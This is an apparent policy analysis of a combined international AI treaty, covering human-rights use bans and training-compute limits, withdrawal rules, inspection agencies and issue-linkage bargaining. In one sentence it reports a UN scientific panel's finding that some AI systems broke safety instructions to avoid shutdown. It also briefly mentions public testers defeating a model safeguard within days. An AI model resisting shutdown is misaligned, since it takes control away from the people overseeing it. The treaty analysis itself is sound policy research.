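Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties in these areas generally had better records than those that had not, but the advantage disappeared once Hathaway allowed for differences such as wealth, war and democracy. No treaty was reliably associated with better practice, and several were associated with worse. In a later article for general readers, Hathaway added that torture was, on average, almost as bad in countries that had joined the Convention against Torture as in those that had not.

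Hathaway's explanation is that ratification also earns a government praise, which it can get without reforming if nobody checks its conduct. But Hathaway also points out that abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or that observers may learn more about abuses in countries that do. The figures don't show that the treaties caused the harm, and fully democratic countries that ratified did tend to have better practices.

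Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by asking who could use a treaty after a government ratified it. A treaty can put a reform on the national agenda, give people an argument in court, or help campaigners organise. In Japan, women's groups used a treaty to press for a law against employment discrimination. In Israel, a small rights group used the Convention against Torture to challenge "moderate physical pressure" in interrogations before the Supreme Court.

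The book tested 118 variables and combined statistics with case studies from Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in these countries have both a reason to organise and a chance of success, whereas people in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question and those in stable autocracies have little chance of winning them.

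Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Researchers usually score countries from the reports of monitoring organisations, which have become stricter over the decades. The same police conduct may therefore earn a worse score now than in 1980. Because more countries have ratified over the same period, ratification can look harmful even when conditions are improving. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2018) corrected for this and found that ratification was associated with greater respect for human rights. This removes much of the support for the most pessimistic reading of Hathaway's results. It is still a correlation, and governments that were going to improve anyway may be more likely to ratify.

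The evidence also suggests which AI use bans would work. Simmons expects a treaty to have less effect the more it threatens a government's hold on power. A ban on scoring benefit claimants threatens few governments, so claimants in a country with working courts might well enforce it, but a ban on tracking the opposition threatens many. Surveillance also makes it harder to enforce a treaty through protest, because people are less likely to join in if the police can identify everyone there.

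Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, treat a country's own courts as the enforcers of human rights treaties. A government that doesn't expect its victims to sue successfully can ratify a treaty and break it with few consequences.

Knowing about a treaty may change what people demand. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, describes surveys of well-informed opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia. All answered a question about limiting the psychological abuse of detainees, and a random half also read that the Convention against Torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified the convention. The results suggested that people who knew about the commitment held their government to it, although answering a survey is much safer than confronting the police.

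### Remedies for individuals

The Council of Europe convention on AI offers a model for enforcement by individuals. Article 14 requires each party to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. Authorities must document systems that could significantly affect human rights and share the information with the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, with the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

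Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for anyone whose rights an AI system significantly affects. Parties must also try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit because of a low score. Under these articles, she should be able to find out how the office used the score, challenge the decision and argue that the office should not be scoring claimants at all. The right to challenge the scoring itself is especially useful for a use ban, because without it the office could correct her score and keep scoring everyone else.

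The duty to provide remedies, however, applies only as far as a party's other international obligations require them, and only in a way consistent with its own legal system, so a government with few human rights commitments has promised little. The two articles don't guarantee compensation, set deadlines or impose penalties like the fines in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. The article doesn't give the woman a right to take her government to an international court.

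A treaty with a real ban on social scoring could offer her more. She would only have to prove that the office had scored her, not that the score was unfair or had caused her to lose the benefit. A court could then order the office to stop scoring and reconsider everyone's claims. For people on secret watchlists, the treaty would also have to require the authorities to notify them once doing so would no longer endanger a genuine investigation.

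Individual remedies would be less useful for enforcing a training limit, because a resident could hardly show that an unreleased model had affected her personally. They would be more useful against wrongful searches and research bans, but the Council of Europe's articles cover only harm from AI systems, so a drafter would have to extend those articles.

### Linking exit to the purpose of the treaty

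A government can also escape a prohibition by leaving the treaty. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) distinguishes leaving because the agreement has achieved its purpose from leaving even though it hasn't. A good agreement should make the first kind of withdrawal more likely and the second less likely.

Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have accepted a limit on training compute, but that some weaker developers have not. The parties would raise the limit step by step as they met "relaxation conditions", which should reflect whether AI development had become safer. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending the whole treaty.

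Good conditions are hard to write because companies would work to satisfy the wording whether or not their systems were safe. A condition might require, for example, that a model resist attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke cites a safeguard that no tester fully defeated in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people defeated it within five days.

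Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events. The main worry is a country outside the agreement catching up, and four months is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

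A five-year term makes sense for a training limit but not for a surveillance ban. Research might one day make a large training run safe, but no technical advance would make it acceptable to track dissidents. If both prohibitions shared one term, a dispute about AI safety research could also end the unrelated protection against surveillance.

Some human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, have no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, parties cannot leave such a treaty unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the covenant in 1997, but the UN Secretary-General replied that it needed the consent of every other party. In 2003, North Korea also announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states don't recognise that withdrawal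 either, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later, so a strict exit rule doesn't restrain a government willing to ignore it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is much easier to leave. A party can give notice of withdrawal at any time without stating a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

### Leaving half a treaty

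Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a party that uses its right to withdraw leaves the whole treaty, unless the text says otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. If a combined treaty followed this rule, a government that withdrew from the training limit because a rival was building data centres would also leave the surveillance ban, and its residents would lose that protection. A government that withdrew to escape criticism of its surveillance would also leave the training limit. If it was a major AI power, the others would have to consider leaving too.

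Article 44 allows a government to end or suspend only certain clauses of a treaty if its ground for doing so, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, concerns only those clauses. The clauses must be separable in practice, continuing with the rest must not be unjust, and the clauses must not have been an essential reason why the other parties accepted the treaty. A package deal might fail this last condition, because each half could have been essential to some states' consent. For example, some states might have accepted the training limit only because they also got the use bans.

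The drafters would therefore have to provide for partial withdrawal themselves. For example:

> A party may withdraw from the training limits on four months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It remains bound by the use bans, from which it may withdraw separately on twelve months' notice.

Letting countries withdraw from the use bans and the training limit separately keeps a dispute over one from ending the other, but a government could then join to get easier access to chips and drop the use bans a year later. The drafters could instead require any country that leaves the use bans to leave the training limit too, much as some trade agreements let a partner withdraw benefits over human rights abuses. But that penalty would endanger everyone, whereas the loss of trade benefits mainly hurts the country being punished. Separate exits are safer, even though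 they make the use bans easier to abandon.

The treaty should also preserve claims over abuses committed before a withdrawal. The Vienna Convention preserves the rights that states have acquired but doesn't mention the rights of individuals. The European Convention on Human Rights keeps a departing state responsible for its earlier conduct. The European Court could therefore rule in July 2023 on the Moscow metro arrest in *Glukhin v. Russia*, although Russia had ceased to be a party in September 2022. Russia has refused to carry out judgments of this kind, so Glukhin has little prospect of collecting the compensation he was awarded.

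## Human rights bodies and technical agencies as supervisors

Most UN human rights treaties rely on committees of part-time experts to establish whether a breach has happened. These committees read government reports and decide complaints. The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons rely on permanent agencies with inspectors and laboratories. A combined AI treaty would need both kinds of work, so its drafters would have to decide whether one institution could do both.

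### How human rights committees work

Nine committees supervise the main UN human rights treaties, and a tenth body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, visits prisons. Governments elect the ten bodies' 172 members, who serve as independent experts without a salary.

Each government that joins a treaty must report regularly on its compliance. The treaty's committee replies with a list of questions, discusses the answers with a government delegation and publishes its recommendations. Some committees now send the questions first and treat the answers as the report. A committee can also review a government that sends no report, but this happened only once in 2024 and 2025.

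A person can complain to a human rights treaty's committee if the government has accepted the complaints procedure and the person has already tried the national courts. The committee reads written arguments from both sides and decides whether the government broke the treaty, but no court enforces the decision. Some committees can also open an inquiry themselves after reliable reports of grave or systematic abuse, and visit the country if its government agrees. The Human Rights Committee, which deals with privacy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, cannot open such inquiries.

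The torture subcommittee has stronger rights of access. A government that joins the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture agrees in advance to its visits and must also set up a national body that visits prisons more often. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement for police databases, with a national auditor checking them frequently and international experts checking them occasionally.

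The UN human rights treaty bodies can't keep up with their work because many member states pay their contributions late. A transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) records that they lost 40% of their meetings in 2025 and 43% in 2026. Two committees would need five years to clear the reports already waiting. If every government reported on time, a committee would review each country about once every 18 years. The United Nations (2025) also counted 1,530 pending complaints in June 2025 and 210 decisions over the reporting period, a backlog of about seven years' work.

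Prison visits have also fallen by about half. The torture subcommittee made four in 2025, although 96 states had joined the protocol, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. At that rate, visiting each country once would take 24 years. Prison inspections, unlike missed discussions, can't be held online.

### Supervision under the Council of Europe convention

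The Council of Europe's AI convention relies mainly on national supervisors. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. A party could give the job to its data-protection authority, for example, or divide it among several regulators. Where practicable, the party must help these bodies cooperate with each other and with its existing human rights institutions.

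Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. The conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. Article 23 does not let it inspect a police database or decide a resident's complaint.

Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. The convention can now take effect no earlier than 1 April 2027, so the first reports would not be due until spring 2029 at the earliest.

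### How technical agencies work

A government first declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras that can reveal tampering between visits. The IAEA (2026) reminded Iran that it aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

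If International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can't account for nuclear material, the agency's Director General reports to its 35-country Board of Governors. The board can find a government in non-compliance and refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

This process can be slow when a government resists. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. According to the *U.S. Statement* (2025), Iran had by then gone more than five years without giving credible explanations. Military attacks damaged Iranian nuclear sites later that month. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

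The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also checks governments' declarations of any chemical weapons they hold and of the industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals. Its inspectors visit a selection of those plants. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a surprise inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, which represents 41 governments, can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The organisation can refer grave breaches to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

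Syria's case shows the limits of relying on declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. Inspectors have gained access to more sites since its government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that its teams had visited eight undeclared locations and obtained more evidence that the former government had withheld information about its programme. An AI agency that relied on a government's register of data centres could be misled for just as long.

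### Comparing their resources and acceptance

The budget figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), an OPCW decision (2025), and *UN financial crisis* (2026), a compilation by ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. The UN figure covers the whole UN human rights office, which does much more than support the committees.

| | UN human rights bodies | IAEA | OPCW |
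|---|---|---|---|
| People | 172 unpaid experts, with support from UN staff | Full-time inspectors and analysts | Full-time inspectors and analysts |
| Budget for 2026 | About $212 million for the UN human rights office | €171.4 million for verification | €33.2 million for verification |
| Work | About 86 country reviews in 2026 | Over 3,000 field checks in 2024 | 210 industry inspections in 2026 |
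| Speed | Usually years | Goal of one month for bomb-grade uranium | Days for a surprise inspection |

Approved budgets can overstate what an agency has to spend. By 9 February 2026 the UN human rights office had received only a fifth of its money for the year, and governments had cut 117 of its posts, most of them already vacant. The technical agencies have milder money problems. The IAEA's regular budget has not kept up with inflation, and 32 governments owed the OPCW money in November 2025.

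The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of what chip inspections might cost. The IAEA reports that its 2024 checks covered more than 1,300 sites, which puts its spending at about €130,000 per site a year. At the same rate, an AI agency would need about €130 million a year to monitor 1,000 data centres. The true cost could be higher, because inspectors would have to monitor each data centre continuously.

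Governments are more willing to accept technical inspectors than human rights inspectors, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Almost every state has a nuclear inspection agreement, but fewer have accepted a separate protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Figures in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) imply that about 138 states have this protocol in force, compared with 96 that accept visits by the torture subcommittee. In both fields, governments sign general promises more readily than they admit inspectors.

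### How far each side reaches into the other's field

The UN human rights office has begun to address how developers build and test AI. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary from the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani, describes the office's June 2026 report on digital technologies. The office wants governments to assess human rights risks throughout an AI system's life, including harms that build up when several AI agents act together. It also recommends independent teams with technical skills, well-funded oversight bodies, and limits on using trade secrets to block access to justice.

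As a precaution, the office also recommends that governments not deploy AI in policing, border control, welfare or the armed forces if they can't effectively reduce the risks. This goes further than the Council of Europe convention, which excludes national defence. But the recommendation concerns deployment in particular settings, so it wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model before anyone deployed it.

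The OPCW already helps investigators of human rights abuses. In June 2018 its parties voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They also told the staff to share information with a UN body that prepares cases against people suspected of serious crimes there. The organisation still has a "stringent regime" for confidential information, according to its deputy head in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). A technical agency can therefore protect industrial secrets and pass on evidence of crimes, at least when most of its members agree.

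The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, covers both human rights and catastrophic risks. Its 40 members include experts from the United States, China and Russia. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing their risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, AI could help novices misuse biotechnology, and developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

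The panel also reports harms to human rights, including sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. It warns that control of the most capable AI by a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability.

The panel is good evidence that one group of scientists can advise on both kinds of prohibition. It is weaker evidence that one agency could enforce both, because the panel doesn't prescribe policy, inspect sites or accuse governments of breaking a treaty. Governments also discuss both subjects at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to supervise anyone either. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, will meet again in May 2027.

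The panel's findings also suggest that any AI supervisor would struggle to find expertise. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to assess the most capable models, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Nuclear and chemical inspectors know how to seal equipment and check inventories, which would help them count chips, but they would need new colleagues to evaluate a model. Human rights lawyers would also need engineers to read a police system's search logs.

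### One inspection under three designs

In the case discussed earlier, a chip inspector discovers that a permitted model in a state data centre is ranking protesters for arrest. Suppose the country has accepted both a training limit and a ban on using AI to track protesters, and its police delete their search logs after 30 days.

#### One agency with two departments

Drafters could create a single agency with a compute department and a human rights department. The inspector would tell the human rights department that evening, and its auditors could use the agency's existing right of entry to copy the logs within days. They would question the police, publish their conclusions and recommend that the government delete the rankings. The agency's director would report the breach to a board of governments.

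The IAEA shows that one agency can have different missions. Its statute, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. But governments welcome the IAEA's help with cancer treatment and farming, whereas the human rights department of an AI agency would mostly accuse them of violations.

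A director who needed a government's help to count chips would be tempted to keep that government's surveillance secret. The treaty could let the head of the human rights department publish without the director's permission. That would prevent the director from suppressing the finding, but the government might then bar the whole agency. Even the EU, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, leaves most enforcement of its use bans to national authorities.

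#### Two bodies under one conference

The treaty could instead create a chip inspectorate and a separate human rights body, each with its own staff and rights of access, and both reporting to one conference of the parties. The inspectorate would have to send the evidence to the human rights body within, say, two days, and the government would then have to preserve the logs. Human rights auditors would visit the police within two weeks, before the 30 days ran out, and publish their findings. The inspectorate would continue to count chips and would take no part in judging the police.

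The conference would consist of governments, which might agree to ignore the surveillance in return for a concession on chips. The treaty could prevent this by letting the conference discuss the auditors' findings but not change or suppress them.

The conference might also underfund the human rights body. Guaranteeing that body a fixed share of a joint budget would help. If the whole budget matched what the IAEA spends on verification, a tenth of it would be about €17 million, roughly half of what the OPCW spends on verification. Governments could still pay late, but the chip inspectorate would then run short of money too, so countries worried about dangerous training runs would have a reason to pay.

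#### A technical agency that shares its findings

The simplest design is a single technical agency that is allowed to give evidence of surveillance to existing human rights bodies. This could work even if the use bans were in a separate treaty. The OPCW's cooperation with the UN investigators on Syria is a precedent.

In this case, though, the Human Rights Committee might not act on the evidence for years, because it couldn't open an inquiry and would have to wait for a complaint or for the country's next review. A protester might not know about the ranking, and could complain only if the government had accepted the complaints procedure, which neither the United States nor China has done. The police would have deleted their logs by the time of a complaint or review, so the agency would have to keep its own copy of what the inspector saw.

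A signed report from a chip inspector would still be valuable evidence once a case began. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court had to infer that the police had used face recognition. Such a report would remove most of that doubt.

### Would governments still admit the inspectors?

Under any of the three designs, a government with something to hide might still shut out the chip inspectors. Supporters of a narrow agency can point out that governments accept nuclear inspectors partly because those inspectors don't judge how the police behave.

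But a narrow, technical mandate doesn't guarantee access. Human rights played no part in the IAEA's findings against Iran, yet Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable", according to the IAEA (2026). Still, a duty to report surveillance would give governments another reason to refuse inspections. The risk would be greatest if a single agency did both jobs, because a government angry at the human rights auditors would also be angry at the agency that employs the chip inspectors.

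The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring chip inspectors to report surveillance they happen to find but barring them from searching for it. Human rights auditors would do the searching, at police stations and ministries rather than data centres.

Chip inspectors would rarely find a city's face-recognition network, since it may need only a few chips. A single agency would therefore gain little from using the same right of entry to check both the human-rights bans and the training limit. Two bodies under one conference would keep most of that benefit and put the training limit at less risk. An agency that only shared its findings would be easier to agree on, but it would miss most face-recognition networks.

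## How bundling two issues changes the bargaining

If one treaty contains both a use ban and a capability prohibition, each government must accept or refuse both, which changes who joins. Political scientists call this bundling "issue linkage". Membership matters because inspectors can only enter countries whose governments have joined the treaty.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known attempts at linkage came from governments trying to use their power on one issue to get their way on another, but they drew attention to a different motive, mutual gain. If one government cares mainly about river pollution and its neighbour mainly about tariffs, both can gain if each concedes on the issue it cares about less.

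Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create room for agreement, but can also reduce or eliminate room that already existed.

### Three states and two treaties

Let *u* be the value a government puts on the use ban and *c* the value it puts on the capability prohibition, each compared with having no such treaty. If the treaties are separate, the government joins each one it values above zero. If they are combined, it joins when *u* + *c* is above zero. Suppose a government likes one rule and dislikes the other. It would join only the treaty it likes if the two were separate, but under a combined treaty it accepts both rules if its gain from one exceeds its loss from the other, and neither if the loss is larger.

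Here are three imaginary states:

| State | Use ban | Capability prohibition | Treaty it joins if they are separate | Value of package | Joins package? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | Use ban | +2 | Yes |
| B | −1 | +3 | Capability prohibition | +2 | Yes |
| D | −5 | +2 | Capability prohibition | −3 | No |

Suppose a treaty needs at least two members to take effect, and a state gains nothing from a treaty it hasn't joined. With separate treaties, only state A wants the use ban, so it never takes effect. B and D join the capability prohibition and gain 3 and 2 respectively. If one treaty contains both, A and B join and gain 2 each, while D stays out. The use ban then takes effect, but the capability prohibition binds A and B instead of B and D.

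Now suppose D hosts much of the world's frontier computing, so a capability prohibition achieves nothing without D. B then loses its gain of 3 and is left with only the use ban, which it values at −1. B refuses too, and A has nobody to sign with. All three states end up with nothing, although B and D could have had a working capability prohibition if nobody had attached the use ban to it.

The result reverses if A hosts the computing instead. A won't join a separate capability prohibition, so that treaty would fail even if B and D joined. A would join the package, so the prohibition would work. Whether bundling helps therefore depends more on whether it attracts the states that host the computing than on how many states it attracts.

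A and B could try to pay D to join the package. They would gain 4 between them and D would lose 3, so a payment of 3.2 would leave all three slightly better off. But B wouldn't agree, because a separate treaty with D is worth 3 to B. Under the package, even if A gave up its whole gain of 2, B would have to contribute at least 1 and would keep at most 1. In any case, governments rarely pay each other cash for concessions, as Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic research.

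Negotiators could instead weaken the use ban until D would accept the package. An exemption for security services might cut D's loss from 5 to 1.5, which would make the package worth +0.5 to D. But the exemption would also reduce A's gain, and if that fell below 1, A would leave. The Council of Europe's negotiators started with a list of bans and ended with a duty to consider bans. A package increases the pressure to weaken the text in this way, because the state that dislikes the use ban can hold up the capability prohibition as well.

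These values can change. Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments redefine and link issues as their knowledge and objectives change. If D came to value the capability prohibition at +6 after a serious accident, the package would be worth +1 to D, and it would join. But outsiders can't observe these values, and D has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of the use ban, because a reluctant government gets better offers.

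### Who wants the issues together

Governments may also disagree about whether to bundle the issues. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want to settle free trade first, because free trade commits them to pollute more and so strengthens their position in later talks on pollution. Countries that import those goods want to negotiate the two together.

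In the AI example, A should want one negotiation, because once B and D have signed a capability prohibition, they no longer need to offer a use ban to get it. But A can insist on a package only if B and D need something from A. For example, if A made the machines that produce advanced chips, it could withhold them until the others accepted the use ban. That would be closer to the use of power that Tollison and Willett found in the well-known cases than to the mutual gain they proposed.

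Bundling also slows the talks. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison, Willett and Sebenius stressed this drawback in early work. The delay grows with the number of countries as well as the number of subjects. Conconi suggests this is why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. A treaty limiting AI training would need almost every country to join.

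The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, is one large precedent for a worldwide package. Governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including rules on investment and intellectual property. A government that disliked the patent rules could still want the access to foreign markets that came with them. A combined AI treaty would need to include something that reluctant governments wanted as much as market access.

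### Punishing a breach in one field with losses in another

After a treaty takes effect, linkage also lets the parties punish a breach of one rule by withdrawing benefits under another. Economists call this enforcement linkage.

Suppose a government would gain 2 by breaking a surveillance ban and lose 1 through the other parties' response, so it breaks the ban. It would gain 4 by breaking a training limit but lose 8, so it keeps the limit. Now suppose the treaty imposes both penalties for any breach. The government would lose 9 whether it broke one rule or both, and could gain at most 6, so it keeps both. The penalty for breaking the training limit was larger than necessary, and linking the two issues uses the excess to deter breaches of the surveillance ban. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power.

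The surplus can run out if one violation becomes valuable enough. If surveillance keeps the government in office, breaking that ban might be worth 7 to it rather than 2. It would then gain 11 and still lose 9 by breaking both rules, so it would break both. With separate penalties it would have broken only the surveillance ban, so linking the penalties can lead to a dangerous training run that would not otherwise have happened.

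Conconi reviews several models in which linkage has similar limits. Bernheim and Whinston showed that if two issues are independent and equally hard to enforce, and the parties are alike, linking the punishments changes nothing, because the temptation to cheat grows as fast as the penalty. Ederington found that linking trade and environmental enforcement brings no benefit when pollution stays inside the country that causes it and the parties punish a breach by ending cooperation permanently. A government's surveillance of its own residents is more like this kind of pollution than like greenhouse gases, although foreigners who care about the victims bear some of the harm.

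In an AI treaty, linking enforcement of the human-rights bans and the catastrophic-risk prohibitions could work only if the penalties fell mainly on the offender. For example, a breach of either could lead to restrictions on the offender's chip imports.

### Making a promise credible

A government can also use linkage to convince others that it will keep a promise. If it would lose something valuable by breaking its word, they have more reason to believe it.

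Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on a hard case, military alliances with buffer states, which are countries between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Other governments hesitate to promise to protect buffer states because they are so likely to be invaded. According to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states with alliances. Third parties also attacked them less often, and their allies opportunistically violated the agreements less often. Allies may have added trade provisions mostly where they already expected the alliance to last, so the provisions may explain only part of the difference.

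A use ban would add little credibility to a training limit. D values the use ban at −5 and B values it at −1, so releasing either of them from it would be a reward. A government's promise to keep the training limit would be more convincing if breaking it meant losing something the government used every day, such as imported chips or a share in a joint research programme.

### Evidence that linkage helps governments agree

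In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) used data on European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 to test whether linkage helps governments reach agreement. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded alliances that formed. Poast added talks that failed, then compared negotiations in which someone offered trade concessions with similar ones in which no one did. Poast estimated that trade offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

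The estimate rests on only 12 negotiations that included a trade offer, out of 308 from 1815 to 1945. Historians may also have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed, and allowing for that reduces the largest possible effect to 23 percentage points. Between 1815 and 1859, when European governments generally put less value on trade agreements, trade offers appear to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points. The sample for that period is very small, but it suggests that adding an issue helps only when the other side wants it.

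Linkage can also work through domestic politics. Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) studied American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Both were more likely to open their farm markets when the negotiating rules tied agriculture to industrial goods. With industrial trade also at stake, more groups had a reason to lobby for a deal. An earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), identified this kind of linkage as the most important source of leverage for major reform.

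A combined AI treaty might gain supporters for both sets of provisions. Human-rights groups might campaign for a limit on AI training that they would otherwise have ignored, and people worried about human extinction might campaign against social scoring. But the treaty could also unite its opponents. An interior ministry that wanted to keep its surveillance cameras and an AI company that wanted to keep training larger models would both have a reason to lobby against it.

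### Trade agreements with human-rights conditions

The most relevant evidence on use bans comes from trade agreements that let one side withdraw benefits if the other violates human rights. *Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton 2005) examined 177 states between 1972 and 2002. It measured murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-level scale based on Amnesty International's annual reports, and controlled for other influences on repression, such as democracy, wealth, trade and a government's past record.

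Governments in agreements with binding human-rights conditions were more likely to reduce repression. Among governments at the second-worst level of repression, those with such an agreement were about six percentage points more likely to improve the following year and two points less likely to get worse. Ratifying the main UN treaties on torture and civil rights had no clear effect.

Hafner-Burton concludes that the conditions have to be binding, but the evidence for this is less clear. In the main model, the estimated effect was −0.255 (standard error 0.12) for binding conditions and −0.265 (standard error 0.16) for agreements that merely mentioned human rights. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so the model doesn't show that enforcement made the difference.

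Individual cases give better evidence of how the pressure worked. After the genocide in Rwanda, the European Community promised the new government reconstruction money under a trade and aid agreement. When the Rwandan army then carried out a massacre while clearing a refugee camp, the European Commission withheld the money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible. A threat was enough to move Pakistan, which introduced a law against child labour while the Commission was considering an import ban over forced child labour, although enforcement remained poor.

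These reforms were often narrow. Côte d'Ivoire gained trade benefits from the United States after modest steps on workers' rights, mainly against child labour on cocoa farms, even though serious violations of civil and political rights continued. In other cases the pressure failed. Zimbabwe gave up the benefits rather than reform, and the governments dealing with China and Russia lacked the political will to impose the conditions.

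In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) suspect that the results reflect who signs these agreements. A government that expects to torture people has little reason to accept a clause under which it would lose trade, so the governments that accept one may be those that would have behaved well anyway.

One study coded 249 trade agreements and covered 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. Its first analysis, like Hafner-Burton's, linked binding human-rights conditions to less repression. It then compared countries that had accepted such conditions with countries that hadn't but were similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human-rights treaties. In that comparison, the link was no longer statistically significant in any of the study's four models.

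This weakens Hafner-Burton's conclusion but doesn't refute it. In three of the four models, the margin of error is wide enough to include the effect that Spilker and Böhmelt found before matching the countries. Their selection argument also doesn't fit well with cases like Pakistan, which changed its law under pressure. On the present evidence, binding conditions can extract particular reforms from some governments, but nobody has shown that they reliably reduce repression.

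### Why results from trade may not carry over

Europe could withhold money from Rwanda while continuing to trade with everyone else, but neither AI prohibition provides a benefit that can be withheld from a single country. A government that dislikes a surveillance ban loses nothing by staying outside it, and a training limit that prevents a catastrophe protects outsiders as well as members. The numerical example left out this second problem by assuming that outsiders get nothing. In reality, D might hope to ignore the training limit and still be protected because others keep it.

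One solution is participation linkage, in which members withhold a separate benefit from states that stay out. In the MIRI draft, the benefit is easier access to chips. In the proposed certification scheme for AI standards, it would be trade in AI products.

Whether such threats work depends on how many countries take part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a global public good, such as a stable climate, creates at best a coordination game. In such a game, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A chip embargo by two small importers would hardly worry D, but one that included every major chip-making country might persuade it to join the treaty. If D made its own chips, even that embargo might fail.

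Trade pressure has worked mostly on countries that depended heavily on the market or aid in question. A state with much of the world's frontier computing would be better able to resist it than Rwanda or Pakistan, and its position might be closer to China's or Russia's. The results of such pressure also tend to be gradual. Raising the chance of less repression next year by six percentage points would be worth having for the people a government might otherwise torture, but the same improvement in compliance with a training limit would leave too many dangerous runs.

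The European Union's tariff scheme for developing countries offers a more flexible way to use such a benefit. Eligible countries receive basic tariff cuts and can get further cuts by ratifying certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accepting monitoring. An AI agreement could give every state that accepted the training limit access to chips, and offer cheaper computing to those that also accepted the use ban. D would need an extra benefit worth more than 5 to accept the use ban, but it could still join the training limit without that benefit.

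## Which governments and campaigns support each kind of prohibition

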